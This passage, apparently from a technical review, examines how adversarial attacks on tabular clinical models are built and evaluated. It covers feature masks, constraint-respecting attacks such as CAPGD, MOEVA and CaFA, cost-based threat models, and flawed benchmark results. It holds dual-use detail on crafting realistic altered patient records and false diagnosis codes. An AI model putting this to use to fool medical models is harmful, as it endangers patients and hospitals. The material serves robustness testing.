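Masking a feature can lengthen the shortest attack but never shorten it, because removing weights cannot increase the length of the weight vector. A neural network has no single weight vector, so the formula uses the gradient at the patient's row instead. This gives an approximation that gets worse as the change gets larger.

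### Masking before or after scaling the step

An attack can obey the mask and still be needlessly weak. Many $L_2$ attacks normalise the gradient, rescaling it to a fixed length so that each step uses a known part of the budget. The programmer can apply the mask before or after this rescaling.

Suppose that a single-step attack on model A has a budget of 1.5 and must leave age alone. Masking first gives the direction (0, 0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. Rescaling it to 1.5 gives a step of (0, 0.9, 1.2) and lowers the score by

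$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 1.2 = 0.75,$$

which exceeds 0.65 and flips the answer. Masking last means rescaling the full gradient to 1.5, which gives (1.38, 0.35, 0.46), and then deleting the first entry. The remaining step has a length of only 0.58, and the score falls by 0.29. Most of the budget went on age, and the mask then threw it away.

A tester who made this mistake would conclude that model A resists a budget of 1.5, when a change of 1.3 is enough to flip its answer. The error is hard to notice because every row the attack produces is legal. Repeating the step can hide or repair the error. On this model, three of the shortened steps are enough to flip the answer. The mistake doesn't affect attacks that use only the sign of each gradient entry, like the original FGSM, because the gradient for age doesn't change the sign for blood pressure.

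*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by computing the gradient over only the alterable features.

### Ranges, one-way changes and categories

Most alterable features can take only certain values. For a numerical feature, the tester sets a lower and an upper limit and clips values that fall outside them. If the feature can change in only one direction, the tester sets one of those limits to its current value. For the coder who can add diagnosis codes but not delete them, the lower limit for each code is its current value, so a 1 can't become a 0. The rule language of Simonetto and colleagues can also express one-way changes, because a rule can refer to a feature's original value as well as its new one. A rule that the two values must be equal makes the feature fixed.

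Clipping can waste budget, as late masking does. If most of a step's length is along a feature that is already at its limit, clipping removes that part and leaves a short step. Masking such a feature whenever the gradient points past its limit prevents this.

Categorical features need more care. Networks usually receive them in one-hot form, with one column per category, a 1 in the patient's category and 0 elsewhere. Smoking status might have columns for never, former and current, so that a current smoker is (0, 0, 1). A gradient step can easily turn this into (0.2, 0.6, 0.7), and rounding each entry separately gives (0, 1, 1), which describes a patient who is both a former and a current smoker.

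TabPGD, a version of projected gradient descent for tables, keeps the encoding valid throughout. It is the first stage of a larger attack in *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025). It adds up the gradients for each category over successive iterations, then switches the patient to the category with the largest total and sets the other categories' columns to 0. It rounds integer features but not continuous ones.

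A one-hot feature should have one mask entry for its whole group of columns. It may also need a list of permitted switches, since a current smoker can become a former smoker but not a never-smoker. Switching category changes two columns by 1 each, so the $L_0$ distance is 2, although only one feature has changed, and the $L_2$ distance is $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). A budget of 0.5 on these columns would rule out every change of category, even those the mask allows.

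TabPGD limits each change in a numerical feature to a fraction of that feature's range. Ben-Tov and colleagues mostly used one-thirtieth. If recorded glucose runs from 40 to 400 mg/dL, the attack can change it by up to 12 mg/dL. But a single extreme reading of 1,000 would raise that limit to 32 for every patient, so a clinical tester would do better to set the ranges by hand.

### Derived features and other dependent ones

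No mask can describe a derived feature correctly, because the feature should change exactly when its ingredients do. A man who is 1.80 m tall and weighs 81 kg has a body mass index of $81/1.80^2 = 25$. If the mask frees the index, an attack may raise it to 27 and leave his weight at 81 kg. If the mask freezes it, an attack may raise his weight to 87.5 kg and leave his index at 25. The index can be 27 only if he weighs

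$$27 \times 1.80^2 = 87.5 \text{ kg}.$$

The solution is to let the attack alter only weight and recompute the index after every step. The gradient has to include weight's direct effect on the prediction and its effect through the index. If $g_w$ is the gradient for weight and $g_b$ the gradient for the index, the total effect of one extra kilogram is $g_w + g_b/1.80^2$. An attack that used $g_w$ alone would underestimate the effect of weight, and might miss it entirely if the model's inputs included the index but not weight.

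Many dependent features have no exact formula. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) estimate them by regression in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*. For each one, they train a model on genuine records to predict its value from all the other columns. Whenever the attack changes something, the model's new prediction replaces the feature's old value. In their intensive-care data, a domain expert marked 45 of 74 features as mutable, and five depended on others. Four of the five had no clear formula: two that describe the patient's diagnosis and affected body system, and the highest and lowest mean arterial pressure from an invasive monitor on the first day.

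Regression keeps a row typical, but not necessarily true to the patient. The predicted value is roughly an average over similar patients, so a man whose blood pressure is unusually low for his condition may be given an ordinary one as soon as the attack changes any feature. Adding only the predicted change to his own value would avoid this. The diagnosis is harder to handle. A patient's heart rate may help predict why he was admitted, but changing the heart rate does not change the reason, and the actor may be unable to alter the diagnosis column.

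Itzhakev and colleagues also check whether the altered rows look genuine. They train a separate anomaly detector for each class and judge an altered row against the class that the model now assigns to it. Mathov's definition uses the true class instead. If the model now classifies a patient with diabetes as healthy, her row is compared with those of healthy people under the first approach and with those of people with diabetes under the second. The first is closer to what an auditor would see. One of the detectors flags any row whose error is more than half a standard deviation above the average. This threshold is strict, because if the errors followed a normal distribution, it would also flag about 31% of genuine patients.

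### Penalties in the loss

The remaining rules are relations between features that the attack can change more or less freely, such as diastolic pressure not exceeding systolic. One way to enforce them is to make each violation count against the attack. Simonetto and colleagues in 2021 translated every rule into a penalty that is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation:

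| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0, a-b)$ |
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a-b \rvert$ |
| Both of two rules | Sum of their penalties |
| Either of two rules | Smaller of their penalties |

Diastolic pressure should not exceed systolic pressure, so a diastolic of 100 with a systolic of 95 has a penalty of 5, before any rescaling of the columns. The attack, called C-PGD, maximises the model's loss minus the total penalty. It performed poorly, finding valid adversarial examples for 9.85% of the rows attempted on a neural network used to assess loan applications.

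A penalty discourages a violation without forbidding it. Suppose that raising the body mass index by one unit without changing weight adds 1.5 to the model's loss and 1 to the penalty. The attack gains 0.5 by breaking the rule, so it will break it and produce a useless row. A much heavier penalty would prevent this but could keep the attack from exploring any useful changes.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, kept the penalties and improved the search. After each iteration, their attack, CAPGD, repairs any feature that a rule sets equal to an expression. It computes the expression and overwrites the feature, as one would recompute a body mass index. CAPGD also carries over part of the previous step's movement and runs from two starting points, the patient's own row and a random row nearby. It starts with a large step size and halves it when fewer than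 three-quarters of recent steps have increased the loss, or when progress has stalled.

With these changes, CAPGD succeeded on all 132 rows that C-PGD had managed, and on another 6,597 that no earlier gradient attack in the comparison could turn into valid examples, across four datasets and five network designs. It still failed completely on one dataset, which contains network traffic and has 360 linear relations. Because inequalities remain penalties, the tester also has to check whether each finished row is valid. If the attack returns an invalid row for a patient, Simonetto and colleagues count that patient as still correctly classified.

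### Evolutionary search

MOEVA, introduced in the 2021 paper as MoEvA2, uses the same penalties but no gradient. It starts with many copies of the patient's row, which obey all the rules because the patient is real. In each generation, it combines pairs of rows, randomly mutates their mutable features and keeps the rows that do best on three separate objectives: a low predicted probability for the original class, a small distance from the original row and a low total penalty. Because the objectives stay separate, a large gain on one cannot simply offset a poor result on another. A row counts as a success only if it changes the label, stays within the budget and has a penalty of exactly zero.

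MOEVA succeeded for 97.48% of rows on the loan network, compared with 9.85% for C-PGD. MOEVA needs the model's probabilities but not its internal workings, so it can also attack random forests. However, CAPGD was up to 75 times faster.

The two attacks also succeed on somewhat different rows. In the 2024 comparison, CAPGD alone succeeded on 477 rows and MOEVA alone on 953. Simonetto and colleagues therefore combined them into the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which tries CAPGD on every row and then runs MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD fails. In 19 of 20 combinations of dataset and network, CAA reduced robust accuracy to a level as low as or lower than any other attack they tested.

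CAA can still miss adversarial examples if it stops too soon. On the network traffic data, one network kept a robust accuracy of 94% at the standard setting of 100 generations. Its robust accuracy fell below 40% at 200 generations and to zero at 1,000. Testers should therefore lengthen the search until robust accuracy stops falling.

### Repair by a logic solver

An attack can fool the model first and correct any rule violations in the row afterwards, instead of discouraging them during the search. The correction can be made with a logic solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of exact statements. The solver either returns a row that obeys all of them or fails to find one.

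Correcting the altered rows can undo the attack. Simonetto and colleagues tried ordinary PGD followed by a solver on two datasets. On the network traffic data, the solver made every row valid, but none still fooled the model. On the loan data, it could repair only 2.43% of rows, and again none fooled the model.

CaFA obtains better results by reducing the work left for its solver, a program called Z3. After TabPGD finds a successful row, CaFA repeats the attack with the least important feature frozen, then keeps freezing one more feature at a time until it makes no further progress. The resulting row has few altered features and tends to violate fewer rules. Z3 may then change only a limited group of features, starting with those that appear in the fewest rules. A binary search finds the smallest group that works.

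A clinical tester has to include the mask among the solver's statements. If an attack lowers the 81 kg man's body mass index from 25 to 24, the solver could restore consistency by making him 1.84 m tall, reducing his weight to 77.8 kg or returning the index to 25. All three rows are arithmetically valid, but the first changes an adult's height and the last cancels the attack.

CaFA also differs in that it mines its rules from the training data. The rules are denial constraints, which are lists of conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. A clinical example would be that no patient has the same height as another, a greater weight and a lower body mass index. This captures the direction of the relation without the formula. CaFA tests an altered row by comparing it with records from the training data. To avoid checking every rule against every record, it keeps only the highest-ranked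 rules and the most useful records for each.

Ben-Tov and colleagues evaluate mined rules for completeness and soundness. A set of rules is complete if every real record passes, and sound if every record that passes could be real. They estimate completeness as the share of unseen genuine records that obey the rules. For soundness, they take records that pass, alter them to break a relation that an expert knows to hold, and count how often the mined rules reject the altered records. Either score is easy to perfect alone, because an empty set of rules passes every real record and a set that rejects everything passes no impossible ones.

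To tolerate errors in the data, CaFA accepts a rule even if up to 1% of the training data violates it. That seems reasonable for the data on phishing pages, bank customers and census incomes that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested it on. In hospital data, the 1% may be patients with a rare disease, and the rule would stop the attack from producing records like theirs, even though they are real. The tolerance applies to each rule separately, so the share of patients who break at least one rule can be well above 1%.

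*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) later used CaFA for its tests on the same three kinds of table.

### Lagrange multipliers

A fixed penalty may be too weak for one rule and too strong for another. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, let the attack adjust each penalty as it runs. They write every rule as $g_j(x+\delta) \le b_j$ and look for the smallest $L_2$ change that satisfies all the rules and flips the label. If a row breaks rule $j$ by an amount $v_j$, the attack's objective rises by

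$$\lambda_j v_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho_j v_j^2.$$

The number $\lambda_j$ is a Lagrange multiplier, and the attack increases it by $\rho_j v_j$ after each iteration in which the violation persists. At intervals, the attack also increases $\rho_j$ for any rule that is still broken, up to a cap. In the earlier example, each unit of violation gained the attack 1.5 and added a penalty of 1. If the row keeps violating the rule by half a unit and $\rho_j$ is 1, the multiplier grows by 0.5 at each iteration, and within a few iterations the penalty exceeds the gain.

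The method has two versions. CAPx finds a separate change for each row, and CAPX finds one change that fools the model on as many rows as possible. In a hospital, CAPX would resemble a glucose meter that reads 6 mg/dL too low for everyone. On the loan data, CAPx had a success rate of 45.2% and MOEVA 19.4% when both had 300 iterations. When Nishad and colleagues gave both attacks more iterations and MOEVA a larger population, the rates were 56.6% for CAPx and 69.4% for MOEVA, though MOEVA took about six times as long per iteration. The "medical" dataset in their tests contains network traffic from medical devices, so results on it are weak evidence about patient records.

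The rules must be differentiable, which suits ranges and ratios better than categories. A user can write them by hand, or the method can learn linear rules from the data by finding a weighted sum of features that is close to zero in every normal record. For systolic pressure, diastolic pressure and pulse pressure (the difference between the two), the weights would be 1, −1 and −1, so a patient with readings of 138, 85 and 53 gives 138 − 85 − 53 = 0.

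Nishad and colleagues then require the sum for an altered row to be no more than one standard deviation above its average. This limits errors in only one direction. If an attack lowers the pulse pressure to 33, the sum is 20 and the rule rejects the row, but raising it to 83 makes the sum −30, which passes. A clinical test would need a limit on both sides and another way to find nonlinear relations such as body mass index.

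### What the four methods guarantee

| Method | What a returned row satisfies | Where its rules come from | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPGD | Equalities it has repaired; the tester must check inequalities | Written by the user | Gradients |
| MOEVA | All the rules, if the search reaches a penalty of zero | Written by the user | Probabilities |
| CaFA | All the selected rules, if the solver succeeds; the tester must check that it still fools the model | Feature types, and relations mined from data | Gradients |
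| CAPX | Nothing for certain; the tester must check every rule | Written by the user, or linear relations learned from data | Gradients |

With any method, an altered row can only be as realistic as the rules it must obey. Simonetto and colleagues had just 30 relations, all linear, for one public set of intensive-care records, and a row that obeys them may still break a relation that nobody wrote down. The four methods above are also searches, so they may miss the true minimum. The formula for linear models does give that minimum, and integer programming, which researchers on recourse have used to leave immutable features unchanged, can find it for some other problems.

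This makes it risky to credit the rules themselves with protecting a model. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe earlier work which found that at most 60% of adversarial examples survived a set of mined constraints, and which argued that constraints make models more robust. TabPGD succeeded 87.6% of the time under constraints of the same type, so the earlier attack had been too weak to find many of the adversarial examples that the constraints allowed.

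### A price for each change

A mask treats every permitted change as equally available, although adding a diagnosis code takes a minute and losing ten kilograms takes months. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replace the distance budget with a budget for cost. Each change to a feature has its own price, and the total is the sum

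$$c(x, x') = \sum_j c_j(x_j, x'_j) \le \epsilon.$$

The penalty for increasing a feature may differ from the penalty for decreasing it. An infinite penalty in both directions has the same effect as a zero in the mask, while an infinite penalty in one direction lets the feature change only in the other. Penalties can be expressed in money, which puts changes measured in different units, such as years and milligrams, on a common scale.

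Their attack changes one feature at a time and needs access only to the model's score. At each step it tries the available changes, with numerical features restricted to a grid of values, and makes the one that moves the score furthest per unit of cost. On a dataset of card payments, it fooled the models for 45% of transactions with a cost limit of 10, 57% with a limit of 30 and 68% with no limit. Success rates at several cost limits are more informative than a single rate, because the reader can look up the rate for the limit that a particular attacker would have.

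Kireev and colleagues also define the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost, and assume that an attacker goes ahead only if the utility reaches some minimum. Suppose a clinic earns an extra $2,000 when a model confirms a diagnosis. Adding a supporting code costs $50 in staff time, and there is a 1% chance that an auditor notices and imposes a $20,000 fine, an expected loss of $200. The utility is $1,750. If the chance of detection rises to 10%, the expected fine is $2,000 and the clinic would lose $50 on average. A mask would be the same in both cases, because the code is equally alterable.

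Setting the prices is difficult because a defender may not know what a change costs the attacker. Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound is enough, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs will also withstand one with higher costs. That works for staff time and fines, but it's less clear what price to put on a patient fasting for a day or skipping a diuretic. Their three datasets concern Twitter bots, card fraud and home loans, so the question doesn't arise there.

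Their experiments also avoid features that depend on each other, so a clinical version would have to combine prices with one of the methods for enforcing relations between features. The price of raising the 1.80 m man's body mass index to 27 would then be the price of gaining 6.5 kg, with no separate price for the index.

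## What do attacks produce when these constraints are left out?

An attack with no mask and no domain constraints typically changes almost every numerical feature in a patient's row, including age. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks of this kind on five public datasets. Two are medical. One has 768 patients and eight numerical features for predicting diabetes, and the other has 569 cases and 30 numerical features for diagnosing breast cancer. The other three cover income (Adult), credit risk (German Credit) and reoffending (COMPAS), and have both numerical and categorical features.

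On each dataset, He and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear support vector classifier and a small neural network. They attacked all three with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. On the medical datasets, they added LowProFool, an attack for numerical tables designed to concentrate its changes in features only weakly correlated with the outcome. They could not include two attacks that respect constraints, because one had no public code and the other needed domain rules that nobody had written for these datasets.

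The attacks on logistic regression probably flipped nearly every prediction, even though their success rates on the diabetes data were only 75% to 78%. The denominator includes patients whom the model misclassified before the attack, and with two classes, flipping those predictions makes them correct. An attack that flips every prediction therefore has a success rate equal to the model's ordinary accuracy, which was 76.6% on the diabetes data. On the Adult data, FGSM had a success rate of 85.0% against a logistic regression with an accuracy of 85.3%.

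### One patient's row under three attacks

Case 19 in the diabetes data is a 24-year-old whom the logistic regression predicts not to have diabetes. Three of the attacks reversed that prediction with these rows:

| Feature | Original | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | LowProFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose after two hours (mg/dL) | 86 | 136.0 | 159.5 | 199 |
| Diastolic pressure (mmHg) | 68 | 63.9 | 62.2 | 56.2 |
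| Skin-fold thickness (mm) | 28 | 29.2 | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| Insulin | 71 | 69.3 | 51.3 | 30.8 |
| Body mass index | 30.2 | 43.2 | 49.0 | 67.1 |
| Age | 24 | 24.3 | 32.7 | 41.7 |

DeepFool makes the patient almost nine years older and raises her body mass index by 62%. If she is 1.60 m tall, her weight rises from 77 kg to 125 kg, and LowProFool raises it to 172 kg. The other features don't rise in proportion. With DeepFool, the skin fold on her upper arm, which also reflects body fat, thickens by only 8%. The raised glucose may be a sign of real disease, so the new prediction is not clearly wrong.

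Limits on each feature's range did not prevent any of this. LowProFool moved a second patient, case 57, to the same glucose (199) and body mass index (67.1) as the first. These are the highest values in the dataset, so the attack had evidently clipped each feature to the range of the data. He and colleagues call such a body mass index unrealistic, but at least one patient in the dataset has it. Case 57, however, could not reach that value, or age almost 19 years, before the model runs.

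Masking age alone would not have helped much either. In the Carlini-Wagner row, the attack makes the patient only four months older and still reverses the prediction by raising her body mass index by 13 points and her glucose by 50 mg/dL. For her, a realistic test depends more on limiting how far weight and glucose can change than on keeping her age fixed.

### A minimum count of impossible rows

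He and colleagues count age and other demographic information as immutable features. Yet they check for changes to immutable features only on the three non-medical datasets, and only in categorical columns such as sex, race and marital status. On the diabetes data, they compare altered values with medical reference ranges, but they do not include age in that comparison.

Their averages nonetheless give a minimum for the diabetes data. Against logistic regression, four of the five attacks changed 7.4375 of the eight features on average, so they left 0.5625 features per row alone. Besides the six features in the table above, the standard version of this dataset has the number of past pregnancies and a score for diabetes in the family. Nobody can change these two or age at will. A row that leaves all three alone has at least three unchanged features. If $q$ is the share of such rows, then

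$$3q \le 0.5625, \quad \text{so} \quad q \le 0.1875.$$

At least 81% of the altered rows therefore give the patient a different age, number of pregnancies or family history. By the same argument, at least 44% give the patient a different age. The Carlini-Wagner attack changed an average of eight features per row. There are only eight, so it must have changed every feature in every row, although some of those changes were tiny, as in case 19.

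### Why some attacks left race and sex alone

On the Adult data, DeepFool's attack on the neural network changed the recorded race in 648 of 6,513 rows (9.95%), sex in 5.3% and marital status in 16.8%. FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack changed none of these in any row, because the one-hot encoding blocked the changes. He et al. warn that this result does not show that the attacks protect immutable features, since none of them has any means of doing so.

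The budget explains the result for FGSM and PGD, since it let them change any column by at most 0.3. Either attack can lower the 1 in the column for a person's recorded race to 0.7 and raise the 0 in another column to 0.3. But if the program then reads the row back as the category with the largest value, the person's race is unchanged. With a budget above 0.5, the same attacks could have switched it.

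Neither DeepFool nor the Carlini-Wagner attack has a budget. DeepFool's largest change to any column averaged 0.42 against the neural network, where it switched many categories, and 0.11 against the support vector classifier, where it switched none. The original design of the Carlini-Wagner attack searches on a transformed scale that keeps every value between 0 and 1, and values close to either end hardly move on that scale. This probably kept the one-hot columns from changing, since they start at exactly 0 or 1. It may also explain why the attack barely changed the age in case 19, because 24 is near the bottom of the age range in the diabetes data.

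Numerical features had no such protection. When FGSM attacked the logistic regression on the COMPAS data, it changed an average of 3.93 features per row. The dataset has only four numerical features, including age. If FGSM switched no categories there, it must have altered age in at least 93% of rows, even though it had no recorded changes to race or sex. DeepFool changed one person's age from 80 to 18 and their number of previous offences from 0 to 38, but left their age group as "Greater than 45".

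An attack on a clinical model can leave fixed features unchanged by accident. If a hospital's table stores sex, race and diagnoses as zeros and ones, an attack with no mask may leave them unchanged at a budget of 0.3 but change them at 0.6. A tester who checked only the run at 0.3 would wrongly conclude that the attack needs no mask.

### How common the omission is

Researchers who develop new attacks do consider realism. Dyrmishi and colleagues used titles and abstracts to judge the focus of the 53 papers they reviewed. Feasibility was the most common practical theme, with 23 papers, and only one paper focused on plausibility, or whether an expert would believe the altered record. Other papers may use a mask without mentioning it in the abstract, so 23 is not a count of the attacks that respect constraints.

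However, the review is a poor guide to clinical practice because it includes only papers that propose a new attack. It excludes papers that apply an established attack, such as those by medical teams that run FGSM from a standard software package. These teams have the least reason to write their own constraints.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compared five attacks on four kinds of model and 11 datasets, only one of which, on breast cancer, is medical. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the basic iterative method (BIM), which resembles PGD without a random start. The benchmark measures how far each attack moves a row, how many features it changes, how much it disturbs the usual relations between features, and how strongly it alters features that normally vary little. It does not measure whether immutable features stay fixed.

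On numerical datasets, FGSM, BIM and PGD changed roughly 80% to 100% of the features in most tests. On the breast cancer data, so did the other two attacks. The benchmark raised each attack's budget until the success rate stopped improving, with no reference to what could happen to a patient. It then used the most common result, which was 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD. Every numerical column was scaled to run from 0 to 1, so if the ages in a table run from 21 to 81, a budget of 0.3 lets the attack change a patient's age by up to 18 years.

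*TabAttackBench* also counts outliers using the Mahalanobis distance, which treats a change as larger when it goes against the usual correlations, for example by raising weight while reducing waist size. FGSM, BIM and PGD had outlier rates at or near 100% on most datasets. On the breast cancer data, even DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which look for small changes, had rates of 67% to 93%. The formula as printed measures the distance from the original row to the altered one, so a row can count as an outlier even if the patient it describes is not unusual.

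### Invalid rows can also flatter a model

Running an ordinary attack and then discounting the rows that could not exist can go wrong, as Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) show in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. Their tool, AURORA, runs several attacks on a model and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. They tested it on a model that detects intrusions in computer networks, using 1,000 records with two numerical and two categorical features. The model is a collection of decision trees built with a program called CatBoost.

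They ran each of three general attacks twice, once without a repair step and once with a final repair that rounds whole-number features and keeps only the largest value in each one-hot group. They also ran A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data. AURORA reduces the weight of a row that is too far from its original or breaks the encoding.

| Attack | Predictions changed | After AURORA's penalty |
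|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, no rules | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| HopSkipJump, repaired | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| A2PM | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Zeroth Order Optimization, with or without repair | 0% | 0% |

Without constraints, the HopSkipJump attack put values as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. Repairing the rows to make their encoding valid roughly halved the attack's success rate. Even the lower rate may be too high for a particular attacker, because the repair doesn't stop the attack from changing features that the attacker couldn't alter.

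AURORA's score is 100 minus the average of three percentages: the success of targeted attacks, the share of changed predictions and the relative loss of accuracy. The penalty applies to the first two. When each percentage came from the most damaging attack, the model scored 73 under the attacks without rules, which AURORA labels "robust", and 13 under the repaired attacks and A2PM, which it labels "not robust". Silva and colleagues use the 73 to warn that a user might misjudge a model. The penalty had removed the impossible failures from that score, but the attacks had not searched for possible ones to replace them.

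The rules account for only part of the gap, because A2PM was used only in the second group. With the repaired attacks alone, the same formula gives 55.5, which still moves the model down a category, to "moderately robust". The choice of rules therefore changed the model's category even with the same attacks.

### A clinical study of post-COVID condition

In *Sex-Stratified Machine Learning for the Prediction of Post-COVID Condition*, Krivonosov, Pazukhina and colleagues (2026) used standard attacks as one check on a clinical model. They followed 1,006 adults whom a Moscow hospital network had treated for COVID-19, and trained separate models for men and women to predict who would have lasting symptoms about six months later. Their best model, a graph neural network, had an average area under the curve (AUC) of 0.589. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops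 the condition higher than a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is chance.

FGSM with a budget of 0.1 reduced the model's AUC to 0.503, and PGD with a budget of 0.3 reduced it to 0.536. The model's inputs were age, smoking and existing conditions such as hypertension and asthma. None of these is a laboratory value, but Krivonosov and colleagues describe the altered inputs as imitating laboratory measurement noise or errors in handling samples.

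The paper does not report which inputs the attacks changed or mention a mask. Age was the only continuous input, and the rest were yes-or-no entries. If the attacks changed age, a budget of 0.1 would allow a shift of a little over a year, and 0.3 about four years, judging by the spread of ages in the cohort. If they changed the yes-or-no entries, they would have produced impossible fractional values, such as 0.9 for a hypertension diagnosis. The model also turns each patient into a graph of relations between features, so the attacks may instead have altered numbers in that graph, and the result might not match any possible record.

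The order of the two results is also suspicious. PGD could make every change that FGSM could, and larger ones, so it should normally do at least as much damage. Its 20 steps of 0.01 could add up to only 0.2, which is less than its budget but still twice FGSM's. Because PGD did less damage, its result can't be the worst case at that budget. The figures are also noisy. For women, FGSM lowered the AUC from 0.582 to 0.466 ± 0.122.

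The experiment therefore shows that small, deliberately chosen changes to the numbers inside this pipeline can remove what little predictive power the model had. It does not estimate the effect of laboratory error. To study real errors in these inputs, a tester could delete or add diagnoses at the rates hospitals miss or wrongly record them, then measure the AUC again.

### Overstated vulnerability, wrong blame and wrong rankings

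When a tester is concerned with a particular actor, every model failure that requires a change that actor could not make inflates the attack success rate. The size of the effect depends on the model. HopSkipJump lost about half of its successes after a simple repair, and ordinary PGD lost all of its successes with the logic solver that Simonetto and colleagues used. If a model ignores age, however, fixing age does not lower the success rate.

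An attack without constraints can also lead a hospital to protect the wrong inputs. Because FGSM moves every feature equally far, a list of the features it changed gives almost no information about where the model is weak. DeepFool is more informative because it moves influential features further. Against the logistic regression on the COMPAS data, it sometimes switched race, which had a large weight in that model, but never sex, which had a small one. If a clinical model relies heavily on age, DeepFool will change age, and the hospital may respond by checking dates of birth more carefully. But it would not learn whether a false medication list or a missing diagnosis code would have been enough to change the prediction.

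Comparisons between models are just as unreliable, since fixing age can reverse their ranking, as it did for models A and B in the worked example. In *TabAttackBench*, attacks on the Adult data needed larger budgets to succeed against two transformer networks than against the simpler models. That advantage might disappear if the transformers depend more on features that the relevant actor can change, but the benchmark did not test this.

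The ranking of attacks has a similar problem. *TabAttackBench* concludes that DeepFool best combines success with changes that are hard to notice, although DeepFool was the only attack in the 2024 experiments that changed race or sex. The benchmark reports that DeepFool altered at most 0.4% of the categorical columns when it attacked neural networks. The Adult data has 99 such columns, so 0.4% is about 0.4 columns per row. Because switching a category changes two columns, as many as one row in five could have a different race, sex, occupation or other category.

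### When finding nothing is reassuring

Defenders of unconstrained tests can reply that such tests are conservative. A model that withstands every change within the budget also withstands the realistic ones, and the tester doesn't need to decide which features are alterable. *TabAttackBench* makes a similar argument for using white-box attacks, which assume the worst case about what the attacker knows.

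The argument is sound if the search is complete. Let $R_{\text{all}}$ be the true robust accuracy when the attacker can make any change within the budget, and $R_{\text{real}}$ the true robust accuracy when only realistic changes count. As long as the budget includes every realistic change,

$$R_{\text{all}} \le R_{\text{real}}.$$

For a linear model, using the formula for the shortest attack is equivalent to a complete search. In the worked example, no change shorter than 0.5 could flip model A's answer, so a patient with that score is safe up to 0.5 under any mask. Ordinary attacks on other models can miss adversarial examples, so the measured figure, $\hat{R}_{\text{all}}$, may be higher than $R_{\text{all}}$. Because $\hat{R}_{\text{all}}$ can then be above or below $R_{\text{real}}$, it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on it.

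Attacks miss many adversarial examples. In the AURORA experiment, Zeroth Order Optimization changed no predictions on the model that A2PM fooled 89.2% of the time. It estimates gradients from the effects of small changes, which usually leave a decision tree's output the same. In *TabAttackBench*, the success rate of BIM against one transformer on the breast cancer data fell from about 35% to almost zero as the budget grew to its maximum. A complete search could not get worse with a larger budget, because every smaller change would still be available. With shorter steps and more iterations, BIM kept a high success rate at large budgets.

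The budget must also be large enough to include realistic changes, and a small $L_\infty$ budget often isn't. With a budget of 0.3, an attack can make a patient 18 years older but cannot add a diagnosis code, which requires a change of 1. A model could withstand every change within that budget and still give the wrong answer when a coder adds one false diagnosis.

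## How vulnerable are clinical models when only alterable features may change?

A clinical model can be easy to fool even when most of its inputs are fixed. The main test case is predicting death in intensive care, because several research teams have attacked models trained on the same public data. The data come from a 2020 competition, the Women in Data Science (WiDS) Datathon, and cover 91,713 patients, 8.6% of whom died.

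Mathov and colleagues prepared a table of 126 features from these data, held 81 fixed and let their attack change the other 45. The attack had a 94.4% success rate on 500 patients. Successful attacks altered 3.5 features on average, and most altered only one or two. About half of the altered features were categorical, although only 21 of the 126 features are categorical.

The attack could make large changes because it had no real distance budget. It could alter all 45 free features and move each one anywhere in its legal range. In an average successful attack, the altered numerical features moved by about 3 units each. The way the data was prepared suggests that a unit is one standard deviation. If so, a heart rate with a standard deviation of 20 beats a minute would move by about 60 beats a minute.

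The 94.4% may also include patients whom the model had already misclassified. For such patients, the attack stops before altering anything. The paper does not report how many there were.

### Success on a substitute model and on a deployed one

The surrogate network was the model that failed for 94.4% of patients. Mathov and colleagues also tested the altered rows on three models made of decision trees, which a hospital would be more likely to use. One was LightGBM, which builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It predicted deaths slightly better than the surrogate (AUC 0.91 versus 0.88).

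| | LightGBM | Random forest | Single decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on unaltered patients | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Fooled by rows made for the surrogate | 27.0% | 20.4% | 23.6% |
| Fooled after the attack was adjusted | 36.3% | 36.3% | 60.5% |

The adjusted attack selected features to alter based on their importance in the tree model instead of their influence on the surrogate, so an attacker would need to know those importances.

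The 94.4% figure concerns whether harmful changes exist for a network that the attacker owns and can inspect. The 20% to 27% figures apply to an attacker who has the hospital's training data but cannot test changes on its model and gets one attempt per patient, such as an outsider who stole the data.

The attack stops changing a row once the surrogate misclassifies it, even if one more change might have made the random forest misclassify it too. Neither set of figures therefore measures how vulnerable the tree models are to an attacker who can query them.

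The improvement from adjusting the attack is also uncertain. The unrounded figures, 36.32% and 60.53%, cannot be shares of 500 patients, because each patient would count for 0.2 percentage points. The adjusted attack must have used a different set of patients, which the paper does not describe.

### Later attacks on the same patients

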